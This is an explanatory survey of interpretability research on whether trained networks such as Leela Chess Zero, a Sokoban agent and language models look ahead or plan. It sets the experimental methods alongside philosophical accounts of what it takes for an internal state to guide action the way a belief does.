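# Lookahead and planning inside trained networks as evidence of belief-guided action

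## What are lookahead and planning, and how are they found inside a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Given an input, such as a chess position or the opening of a poem, the network computes further numbers, called activations, layer by layer until it produces an output, such as a move or the next word. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In several networks, researchers have found activations that represent future steps or outputs, including a later move in a chess line, the route of a box through a puzzle, and the rhyme word of a line not yet written. Changing those activations can change what the network does, which raises the question of whether they guide its actions in the way a belief guides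 a person's.

It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone how a network makes its choices. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a network with a program that explores variations, but the network can also play by itself, with one pass through its layers per position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) put its rating in that mode above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. A human player that strong calculates what will follow a candidate move. The network might do something similar, or it might rely on a very large number of learned rules about what good moves look like. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that it does look ahead in some positions.

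The same doubt arises in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. One type of agent plays it better when given extra computing time, as a planner would. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does not accept this as proof of planning, because some other mechanism might produce planning-like behaviour in the levels tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, makes the more general point that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways. A bad move doesn't show that lookahead was missing either, because a network can compute the right continuation and play something else, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) discusses.

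### Heuristics, lookahead, search and planning

A *heuristic* is a learned rule for picking an action from features of the current situation, without considering later steps. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, a move after which the knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks often win material, and a network could learn to play them just from how the pieces are arranged.

Suppose White can move a knight to c7, where nothing can capture it and it attacks both the king on e8 and the rook on a8. A network that plays this move because the pattern usually works is using a heuristic. *Lookahead* means computing something about later steps and using it to choose the present one. Here the network would compute that the king must move out of check and that the knight can then take the rook, and this would be part of why it plays the knight to c7. (If each player's turn counts as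 one move, the capture is the third move.) *Search* is lookahead that compares several possible courses of action, so the network would also compute what follows from another move, such as a queen check, and compare the two lines. *Planning* means forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. A planning network would consider that the knight might be trapped on a8 after taking the rook, and would count that against the line before deciding whether to play it.

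Every one of these networks might well play the knight to c7.

Search and planning overlap heavily. A process is search if it considers more than one candidate, and planning if predicted consequences determine its choice. Evidence of lookahead is not necessarily evidence of either. Jenner and colleagues, for example, tested Leela for lookahead along a single line of play and left open whether it compares lines.

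Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The agent can make these predictions in any way. Earlier definitions required an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts what the environment will do, as in the game-playing program MuZero. Bush and colleagues needed a definition that did not assume in advance whether an agent plans. Researchers use the term more loosely for language models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls planning behaviour "a broad term that has many facets", and researchers often apply the word to any internal state that anticipates later text, whether or not anyone has shown that the model weighs alternatives.

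### The networks and their training

Language models, and the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, are transformers. A transformer treats its input as a set of positions. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of a word; in Leela, each of the 64 squares on the board is a position. At every position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers, so information from an early layer can persist into later ones.

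Information travels between positions through *attention heads*. For each pair of positions, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one takes from the other. In Leela, any square can take information from any other, so each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and each of the 15 layers has 24 heads. Leela's two outputs come from a policy head, which gives probabilities over moves, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. In a language model, a position can take information only from itself and earlier positions, and the next word comes from the state at the last position after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Any information the model holds about a word it will write several words later must therefore be at a position that already exists.

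The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a *recurrent* network, which keeps a memory and repeatedly passes it through the same weights. It runs three rounds of computation before each step in the game and carries its memory over to the next step. The memory is laid out like the board, as an 8-by-8 grid, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The repeated computation gives the agent room to produce an intermediate result and revise it before acting.

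How surprising it would be to find lookahead in a network depends on how the network was trained. Leela's network learned to imitate the output of an earlier model that ran Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many continuations from a position and tallies how they turn out. Its training data therefore contain the results of lookahead but not the steps. The network has to reach a similar answer in a single pass, and the training doesn't dictate whether it does so by lookahead or by shortcuts.

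In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The Sokoban agent learned this way over 250 million steps. It is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no world model, so any ability to predict the consequences of a push must have developed inside the network because it helped the agent earn reward.

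Language models learn mostly by *next-word prediction*. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens in a text, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. Developers then usually add post-training, in which the model imitates example dialogues and learns to prefer the better of two answers. Next-word prediction doesn't score plans, but it may still encourage lookahead, though less directly than Leela's training did. People who write verse often know how a line will end as they write it, so a model that anticipates the rhyme may better predict the words before it.

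### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. To test whether an agent's activations contain the future route of a box, researchers record activations over many games, label them with what the agent later did, train the classifier on some games and test it on others. A high score shows that the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can read.

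A probe's success may also mean that the probe computed the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats the warning that a complex probe can infer features the network never uses, so researchers prefer linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations. They also run controls. Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. Bush and colleagues gave theirs the raw board instead of the agent's activations, which is an important check when the information concerns the future, because much of the future can be predicted from the current board. Another control assigns random labels to the inputs. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, and low selectivity suggests that the probe could have learned almost anything.

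Even if a probe passes all of these tests, the network may not use the information the probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes between the availability of information and its causal use, and Laubrock found a clear case of this difference. In every language model he tested, probes could detect whether a statement containing a negation was true with perfect or near-perfect accuracy, but several models that had not yet gone through post-training did not use this information in their answers. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to detect it.

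Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it depends on. One method, *activation patching*, replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one layer and position with the saved values, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

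The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. If copying activations from an altered input into a normal run breaks the correct output, the normal run needed the activations that were replaced. If copying activations from the normal run into the altered one restores the correct output, those activations were sufficient to restore it. The chess experiments copy from an altered board, for instance one with a piece added or removed, into a normal run, so they test what the network needs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes what reading and intervening can show in language models: probes find "planning-compatible representations", and only patching can establish "causally active planning sites".

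Many of these experiments report effects in *log odds*. If the network gives the best move a probability p, its log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. A drop of 1.5 always divides the odds by about 4.5, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. It takes a move from 50% to 18%, but from 99% only to about 96%.

Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. If Heimersheim and Nanda had patched from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, they would have found where the model keeps the language of the prompt and perhaps nothing about landmarks. A large effect shows that the output depends on a place in the network, but not what that place represents. For example, the output may depend heavily on the activation at the square where a piece will land, but showing that this activation represents the landing takes more work. A small effect can also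 mislead, because other components sometimes take over when a researcher disrupts one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

An effect measured by changing one component at a time may not hold when another component also changes. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove that for some idealised connections, single-site patching completely misses certain interactions between components. But when they tested a well-studied pair of components in GPT-2 small, an early language model, they found that changing the upstream component altered the downstream component's effect by a median of only 2.62%.

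*Ablation* sets a component to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, to see what it contributed. It is blunter than patching because it can remove everything the component carries at once. The activations for the Colosseum sentence, for example, also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states where something is. Zero has no special meaning for the network, so the result may also be a state unlike any it normally computes. Narrow ablations are more informative. Setting a single attention weight to zero stops one head from moving information from one square to another, and leaves the head's other 4,095 weights unchanged.

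*Steering* adds or strengthens a chosen direction v in the activations, changing an activation h to h + αv, where α is the strength. One common way to find v is to average the activations over inputs that have some property and subtract the average over inputs that lack it. In language models, v is often the direction of a *feature*, one of the interpretable components into which researchers decompose the activations, such as one active for the word "rabbit". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) obtain features by training a more readable substitute for parts of the model. The substitute can work differently from the original. For a small test model, the best version agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only half of the cases tried. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their findings by perturbing the features and seeing whether the model responds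 as the substitute predicts.

Successful steering shows that a state *can* produce a behaviour. It is less certain that the state does so in ordinary runs, especially when the intervention is strong. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15, and shows that common interventions, including patching, often take activations outside the network's natural range. Sometimes this is harmless because the later layers do not respond to the difference. But it can also switch on pathways that are inactive in normal runs and that happen to produce the behaviour the researcher hoped to see.

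Researchers can test whether a patching effect is only the result of a general disturbance to the network. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), patching at one position recovered 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next position recovered none, although the activations at both had departed from normal by about the same small amount. A general disturbance should have had an effect at both positions.

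## What must a state do to guide action as a belief does?

Patching and steering can show that a network's choice depends on an internal state, but beliefs affect action in a more specific way. A walker who believes that a bridge has collapsed takes another road because of what she believes and where she wants to go. The *action-guiding role* of a belief is the part it plays in producing behaviour by giving an agent information about how to reach its goals. Philosophers have described this role in enough detail for researchers to derive conditions they can check in a network.

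### Belief as a map

In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map "by which we steer". A map can be right or wrong about the land, but it doesn't set the destination. Someone who wants to reach the river and someone who wants to avoid it can use the same map.

Ramsey was writing about general beliefs, such as the belief that arsenic is poisonous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) explains that he denied such a belief could be a map with infinitely many entries, because nobody could steer by a map like that. He took it to be a rule for judging: "If I meet a φ, I shall regard it as a ψ". Such a rule resembles a heuristic, but it leads to a judgment, and what the person then does depends on what she wants. A poisoner and a cook can both judge that a white powder is poisonous, yet act differently because they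 want different things. A heuristic for knight forks, by contrast, leads straight from the pattern on the board to the move.

David Armstrong took the map more literally. *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) treats beliefs about particular facts as structures in the mind that "map" reality. Each element of the map gets its meaning from the believer's capacities to act selectively towards the sort of thing it represents. General beliefs are dispositions to extend the map, much as brittleness is a disposition to break. On this view, a chess player's belief that a rook stands on a8 is part of her map, while her knowledge of how knights move is a disposition to add the squares a knight could reach. A network's *transition model*, its information about what state follows from a given state and action, might also be a disposition, consisting in how the network computes one state from another. A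 probe looking for a stored list of rules would then miss it.

### What beliefs do together with desires

A belief produces no particular action by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that it will rain, but who will take an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep the water off and wants to stay dry. *Functionalists* therefore define beliefs and desires by what causes them and by what they cause in combination. On their view, it doesn't matter what a belief is made of, so it makes sense to ask whether a network's activations could do the same job as a person's neurons.

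In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske added a requirement about why a state has its effects. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points downwards, so the magnets lead the bacteria away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets carry information about where the safe water is and steer the bacteria, but Dretske did not credit the bacteria with beliefs. According to the encyclopedia's entry on belief, he thought that a believer needs an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly by learning from experience and ready to guide behaviour.

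Learning matters to Dretske because it can make what a state indicates part of the reason it causes what it does. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on, because pressing then brings food. The state that registers the light gains control over the pressing *because* it indicates the light. By contrast, the magnet in any one bacterium would pull the same way even where north led to the surface. Neural networks look more like the rat. Training adjusts how strongly later layers respond to an earlier state, depending on whether the response improves the output, so a state can acquire its influence through the information it carries. But training can also give a state influence for other reasons, such as a coincidence in the training data, so one has to show for each state which of these happened.

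### Success and content

None of this explains what makes a state the belief that some food is poisoned rather than the belief that it is cold. In 1927 Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey thought the chicken could be said to believe that they are poisonous.

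In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed this suggestion into a theory now known as *success semantics*. On this theory, a state is a belief that P if it is disposed to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P were true. For example, a chess player's state is the belief that her knight can take the rook if it combines with her desire to win material to make her play moves that would win material if the knight could take the rook. If the knight can't take the rook, her belief is false and her plan fails.

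One objection is that the theory is circular. It explains what beliefs are about by what would fulfil the agent's desires, but a functionalist will also want to explain what desires are about by what the agent's behaviour would bring about if her beliefs were true. We can learn from these two definitions that beliefs and desires fit together, but not what either is about. Whyte replied that the content of some basic desires can be fixed without mentioning beliefs. A basic desire is for whatever makes it go away and also reinforces the behaviour that led there, as eating cherries does for a desire to eat cherries. But if a person wants real cherries and can't tell them from imitations, the imitations would satisfy her just as well. Whyte proposed to ask what would satisfy her if her senses were better. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that what counts as "better" depends on what she wants, which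 makes the account circular again.

The objection has limited force for the Sokoban agent, because the puzzle's rules and the training reward define success without reference to the agent's internal states. Leela's case is less simple than it looks, because its network learned to imitate an earlier model's choices. Winning is the point of the game, but it was not exactly what training rewarded. No rule determines what a language model is trying to achieve in the middle of a poem, so any claim that its behaviour would succeed "if P were true" first needs an argument about its goal.

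### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

The philosophers above had people and animals in mind. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria for language models. Decision theorists usually infer what people believe from their preferences and bets, but it is unclear whether a language model has preferences, and it can't receive the winnings from a bet. However, researchers can read and edit every activation. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a way the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark to work out what to write. A representation can satisfy each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

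*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. It matters partly because true beliefs should help explain the model's success. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes most claims about future world events. It is easier to test in chess and Sokoban, where the rules determine what would follow from a move.

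*Coherence* means that the representation respects logic and meaning. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence should not change how the model marks it. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested truth-detecting probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

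*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion partly serves the researcher. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but then a probe trained on cities would not show what the model believes about anything else.

*Use* is the criterion that matters most for action. The model must tend to use the representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when it determines its output. Changing the model's beliefs from false to true should generally make it better at whatever it is doing, and the reverse should make it worse. A change in output when researchers alter the representation is therefore not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers ask a model whether a statement is true, then push its activations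 from the "true" direction to the "false" one. Systematically worse answers would be evidence of use.

They also explain why use is hard to test in general. More true beliefs will help a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive, but its output will be quite different in each case. Someone who doesn't know the model's goal therefore can't predict what a change in belief should do. Use is much easier to test with grammar. After the word "People", a model will probably favour "are" over "is", and if researchers change its representation of the noun from plural to singular, it should switch to "is".

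### The five conditions

These accounts can be combined into five conditions for a state that guides action as a belief does:

1. *Accuracy*: the state tracks how things are or would be.
2. *Use*: changing the state changes the choice.
3. *Content-appropriate effect*: the choice changes in the way the altered content would make sensible.
4. *Combination with separate goals*: the state works together with a separate goal, so that a different goal yields a different action.
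5. *Availability across tasks*: the state is available for more than one task.

An agent that looks ahead has to represent the results of actions it may never take, so accuracy includes being right about what would happen as well as what is already the case. If a chess network represents the capture of a rook two moves after a check, the test is whether that capture would be available. Comparing the state only with the moves the network later plays is a slightly different test, because an intention would also match those moves.

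"Use" is narrower here than in Herrmann and Levinstein's paper, where it also includes the content-appropriate effect. The two need different evidence. Suppose researchers disrupt the activation that represents the capture on a8, and the network becomes less likely to play the fork. This shows that the network uses the activation, but damage to almost anything the fork depends on might have had the same result. Researchers would have evidence of a content-appropriate effect if they changed the activation to represent the rook on another square and the network then preferred whichever move would win the rook there. According to success semantics, the new choice should be one that would serve the network's goal if the altered content were true.

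Researchers have met this standard in at least one simple case. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, and when they flipped one square, the network's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future sequences of moves, so a state can have an effect appropriate to its content in a network that does not plan. Likewise, a person who refuses a dish because she believes it is poisoned need not have compared any plans.

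The requirement of a separate goal comes from the functionalists, and the liar in Herrmann and Levinstein's example illustrates it. If a network represents that a knight can take a rook, and its goal changes from winning to losing, it should now tend to avoid the capture for the same reason it used to seek it. The requirement of availability across tasks, which is about whether the network can use a representation for several purposes, is partly based on Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, which is about whether researchers can read a representation the same way across subjects. The entry on belief describes the corresponding requirement for people, that a belief should be ready for use in reasoning about what else is true and in working out how to get what one wants.

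The list omits coherence because it applies mainly to sentences, and the representation of a box's route has no obvious negation. As a looser counterpart, a planner's representation of the box's route ought to fit its representation of the route the player must walk to push it.

Not everyone would accept this list. Ramsey would require less of the chicken, because he held that the beliefs of animals without language are dispositions to act, and nothing in his example requires the chicken to use its belief for a second task. Herrmann and Levinstein would put coherence back on the list but would not require separate goals, since they allow that a language model might have beliefs without desires. Dretske would also require the state to have acquired its influence through learning. Some philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* hold that a belief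 is by its nature directed at truth, so a state that merely happened to be accurate would not qualify. Others define belief by patterns of behaviour and would not require an inner state.

Millière and Buckner add the condition that a representation must be able to be mistaken, which rules out a state that merely responds to its causes. On the theories they survey, whether a state can be mistaken depends on its function, meaning what selection or training shaped it to track. They also describe a test for a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe reads the model's internal state as "plural". If it does, they change the state to "singular" and see whether the model writes the correct verb. The same test would work for a chess network that makes a bad move. If the network represents a reply that isn't available, and correcting this leads it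 to a better move, something like a false belief probably caused the blunder.

### A thermostat, a traveller and a reflex

A traveller with a map easily passes this test if the state in question is her understanding of the map, not the paper itself. Her map correctly shows a bridge north of the village. If somebody redraws the bridge to the south, she walks south, which would be the right way to cross if the bridge were there. If she wants to avoid the bridge toll, she can use the same map to find the ford. She can also use it to choose a campsite or give a stranger directions.

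A thermostat meets four of the five conditions. It contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature of the room. If someone bends the strip as though the room were cold, the heating comes on, which would be sensible in a cold room. The dial setting is something like a separate goal, since at 20 degrees the heating stays off if the dial is set to 18 and comes on if it is set to 22. But the thermostat fails on availability across tasks, because it can't use the temperature for anything else, such as deciding whether to open a window. We shouldn't make too much of the other four conditions, because a very simple device can satisfy them for one quantity and two actions.

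The blink reflex fails two conditions. When something flies towards a person's eye, a signal carries that information to the eyelid. Blocking the signal prevents the blink, and triggering it artificially produces a blink that would have been useful if something had been coming. However, a patient who wants to keep her eye open for the optician blinks anyway, and the reflex signal only closes the lid. (She may also see the instrument coming and be able to describe it, but that involves other states.) A state in a network could likewise carry accurate information about a future move and still have a single fixed effect on the next one, whatever the network's goal.

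### The argument for belief-guided action in networks

The case for treating the states found in these networks as belief-like can be stated in three premises:

1. Some networks have states that represent future events.
2. These states drive the networks' choices.
3. Whatever drives choice by representing how things are or would be plays belief's action-guiding role.

Therefore, these networks have states that play belief's action-guiding role.

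The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that the states affect the network's choice because of what they represent. A patching effect alone does not show that they do.

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from probes of Leela, the Sokoban agent and language models. The premise is in doubt where a probe could have computed the answer itself, or where an apparent plan in a language model has another explanation.

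The case for the second premise depends on interventions. Ablation and patching in Leela mainly test whether the network uses the state. Attempts to redirect the Sokoban agent or replace a planned rhyme also test whether the state's effect on action fits its content. When a network finds the right continuation but plays a different move, this counts against the premise, at least in that position, because the state was present but did not decide the move.

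The third premise is a claim about belief, so more experiments on the same states would not settle it. The thermostat is a problem for the premise as it stands, because anyone who accepts it must say that the thermostat's strip plays belief's role, deny that the strip represents the temperature, or deny that switching on the heating is a choice. A stricter version would require all five conditions, including separate goals and more than one task. Another problem is that intentions also represent the future and drive action, so a state that represents the network's own move after next may be closer to a decision than to a belief.

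The stricter version is hard to test on the game-playing networks because training gave each a single objective. If the Sokoban agent's goal is always to put the boxes on the targets, researchers can't easily tell a representation that serves this goal from one that has the goal built into it. Language models are more promising test cases because a prompt can give the same model a different goal.

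## Does a chess network consider future moves before choosing one?

Jenner and colleagues used difficult chess puzzles to argue that Leela looks ahead. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, about as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers ran it without the usual search program, so any lookahead had to happen in the network's activations.

A chess move takes a piece from a source square to a target square, and Leela's policy head scores a move using only the final activations at those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that earlier layers would similarly keep information about a future move on the squares it involves, which gave them particular squares to examine.

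Leela normally receives the previous positions of the game as well as the current one. An altered board has no real history, so the researchers trained the network a little further until it behaved the same with or without that history. The retrained version was as strong as the original at solving puzzles and in games between the two.

### The puzzles and the altered boards

People can play many positions well without calculating, and Leela may be able to as well. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted positions in which calculation should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning first move and comes with its *principal variation*, the best sequence of moves for both sides. Every variation included at least the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's second move.

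Jenner and colleagues filtered the puzzles with a much weaker chess network, with only 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle if the weaker network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which favours lines where the reply is more or less forced. (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which applies the same filter, puts the two limits for the weaker network at 5% and 70%.) About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the total. Jenner and colleagues chose the limits by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on their results.

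The researchers also used the weaker network to choose the altered boards for patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. An alteration qualified if it cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the weaker network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. From the qualifying boards, the researchers chose the one that changed the weaker network's probabilities least. The alteration therefore spoils the winning move for a subtle reason. Placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the square the piece will land on would usually fail this test, because even a weak network responds to that.

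The weaker network is only a rough stand-in for heuristics, because Leela has about 280 times as many weights and could have learned more elaborate ones. The filter makes lookahead more likely, but showing that Leela looks ahead requires evidence from inside the network.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

In the main example, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black must capture it with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The knight sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. The altered board differs from the real one only at h6. A pawn there would block the rook, so White would lose the knight without giving checkmate.

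Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching had its largest effect at h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, the largest effect was at h4, where the rook will land, and in the late layers it was at g6, where the knight will land.

The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because every difference between the runs starts at h6 and the policy head scores the knight move partly from g6. The effect at h4 is more interesting because the boards are identical there. The activation at h4 can differ only because information has arrived from h6, and Leela's preference for the knight move depends on that activation.

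The same pattern holds on average across all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, a drop that would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%.

For comparison, the researchers took whichever of the 61 other squares had the largest effect in each puzzle. The average fall in log odds was 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it selects squares by their effect, while the principal variation fixes the third move's target in advance. Even so, a fall of 1.88 would lower a move's probability from 90% to 58%, so it would still be Leela's first choice.

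### How the information reaches the first move

If information at h4 affects a decision about g6, some part of the network has to carry it there. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. They noticed that this head often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In 29.8% of puzzles, the attention weight for that pair of squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights.

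They then set this one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The single weight's effect is surprisingly large, given that the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position.

The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target is most important after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move to an earlier one. But in most puzzles the loss was smaller than 1.5, so the network probably has other ways to move this information.

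### Working out what the third move achieves

Knowing that a rook could go to h4 is useful mainly if the network also knows what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues found a group of heads that may supply this information. In these *piece-movement heads*, the attention pattern resembles the legal moves of one type of piece. In a knight head, information travels mainly between squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting the patterns, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads.

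Such heads would help the network work out what the pieces already on the board attack. To test whether they also help with a piece that has not yet arrived, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that moves there. In the g6 puzzle, they would block information leaving h4 through the rook heads, so that the rest of the network could not represent what a rook on h4 attacks. They would keep only the connection from h4 to the rook's source square, d4, so that the network could still represent the rook move itself.

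They ran this experiment on puzzles whose principal variation continues after the third move, because in those puzzles the consequences still have to be worked out. The g6 puzzle did not qualify because it ends in mate. In 60% of the qualifying puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Making the same cut in the heads for other pieces or at a random square had little effect.

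This result is relevant to planning as well as lookahead because it suggests that Leela's choice of move depends on what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached. The heads probably have simpler uses too, and the experiment does not show what the network computes from the information they carry.

### Reading the third move

To check whether the network's activations also identify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find its target square when given the first move's. For each square y on the board, the probe computes

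score(y) = (U·a) · (V·b) + c,

where a is the list of 768 activations at y, b is the list at the first move's target, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each list to 32 numbers. The number c is a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the prediction. The design imitates L12H12, which computes part of its attention weights in the same way.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Applied after layer 12, it found the right square 92% of the time. Its accuracy was only 15% on the copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. A second probe of the same form then predicted which square the piece would come from.

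Because of the filter, the third move in these puzzles is both the best move and the one Leela would play at that point. The probe therefore can't distinguish a representation of the best move from a representation of the move Leela will play.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied these methods to later moves, the fifth and seventh, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Few puzzles are that long, so Cruz relaxed the filter for the seventh move and collected about 2,200 puzzles.

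Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The effects were small at the seventh move, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's lookahead.

The results depended strongly on the type of puzzle. Cruz classified puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and numbered the squares in the order in which they appear. The g6 puzzle is of type 112, because the first two moves both land on g6 and the third lands on a new square. Patching had very different effects depending on how the last three moves in a sequence were related:

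| What happens in the three moves | Third move | Fifth move | Effect of patching the last move's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The opponent moves a piece, and the player captures it | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

L12H12 follows roughly the same pattern. In type 11223, for example, it carries information from the fifth move's target directly to the first move's. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. Some types don't fit the pattern. In type 12334, L12H12 mainly carries information from the third move, although Cruz's hypothesis predicts the fifth.

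The same ordering appears at the third and fifth moves, which suggests that the network applies one procedure at different depths instead of learning a separate rule for each. However, we would also expect the large differences between types if training had produced specialised mechanisms for common tactics. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

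### Does the network compare different lines?

Jenner and colleagues did not study search. To test for it, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela's output was split between two first moves, each leading to a different line of play.

A puzzle qualified only if Leela gave each of the two first moves at least 30%. After either of them, Leela had to give at least 70% to one particular reply, and then at least 70% to one particular third move. One of the lines had to be the principal variation, which had to be three moves long and not end in mate. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, so that patching could separate their effects. The puzzle still had to be hard for the weaker network, and the altered board had to spoil both lines. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions. Cruz plots the patching results for four types, containing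 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

Call the lines A and B. Patching the target of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. This is almost guaranteed because the two moves share most of the probability, so lowering one tends to raise the other. If both start at 50% and patching halves the odds of B, A rises to 67% even if nothing about A has changed.

The third moves are more informative. Patching the target of B's *third* move often made A's *first* move more likely, and the same held with A and B swapped. Leela's preference for starting line B therefore depended partly on information about where that line would lead. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one clear line, and they were clearest in the puzzle types to which L12H12 responds strongly. In many of the puzzles, Leela also favored one line more than the design intended, which may have weakened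 the effects.

This is evidence that Leela searches, in the sense of considering more than one line, at least in a small set of unusual puzzles. It is weaker evidence that Leela ever compares one line with another. Cruz found that in these puzzles L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but not from one line to the other. Perhaps the two lines develop in parallel and compete only at the end, when the policy head turns the scores of all moves into probabilities that add up to 100%. A search program such as Monte Carlo tree search also uses what it has found so far to decide which line to explore next, but Cruz's test could not detect whether Leela does this.

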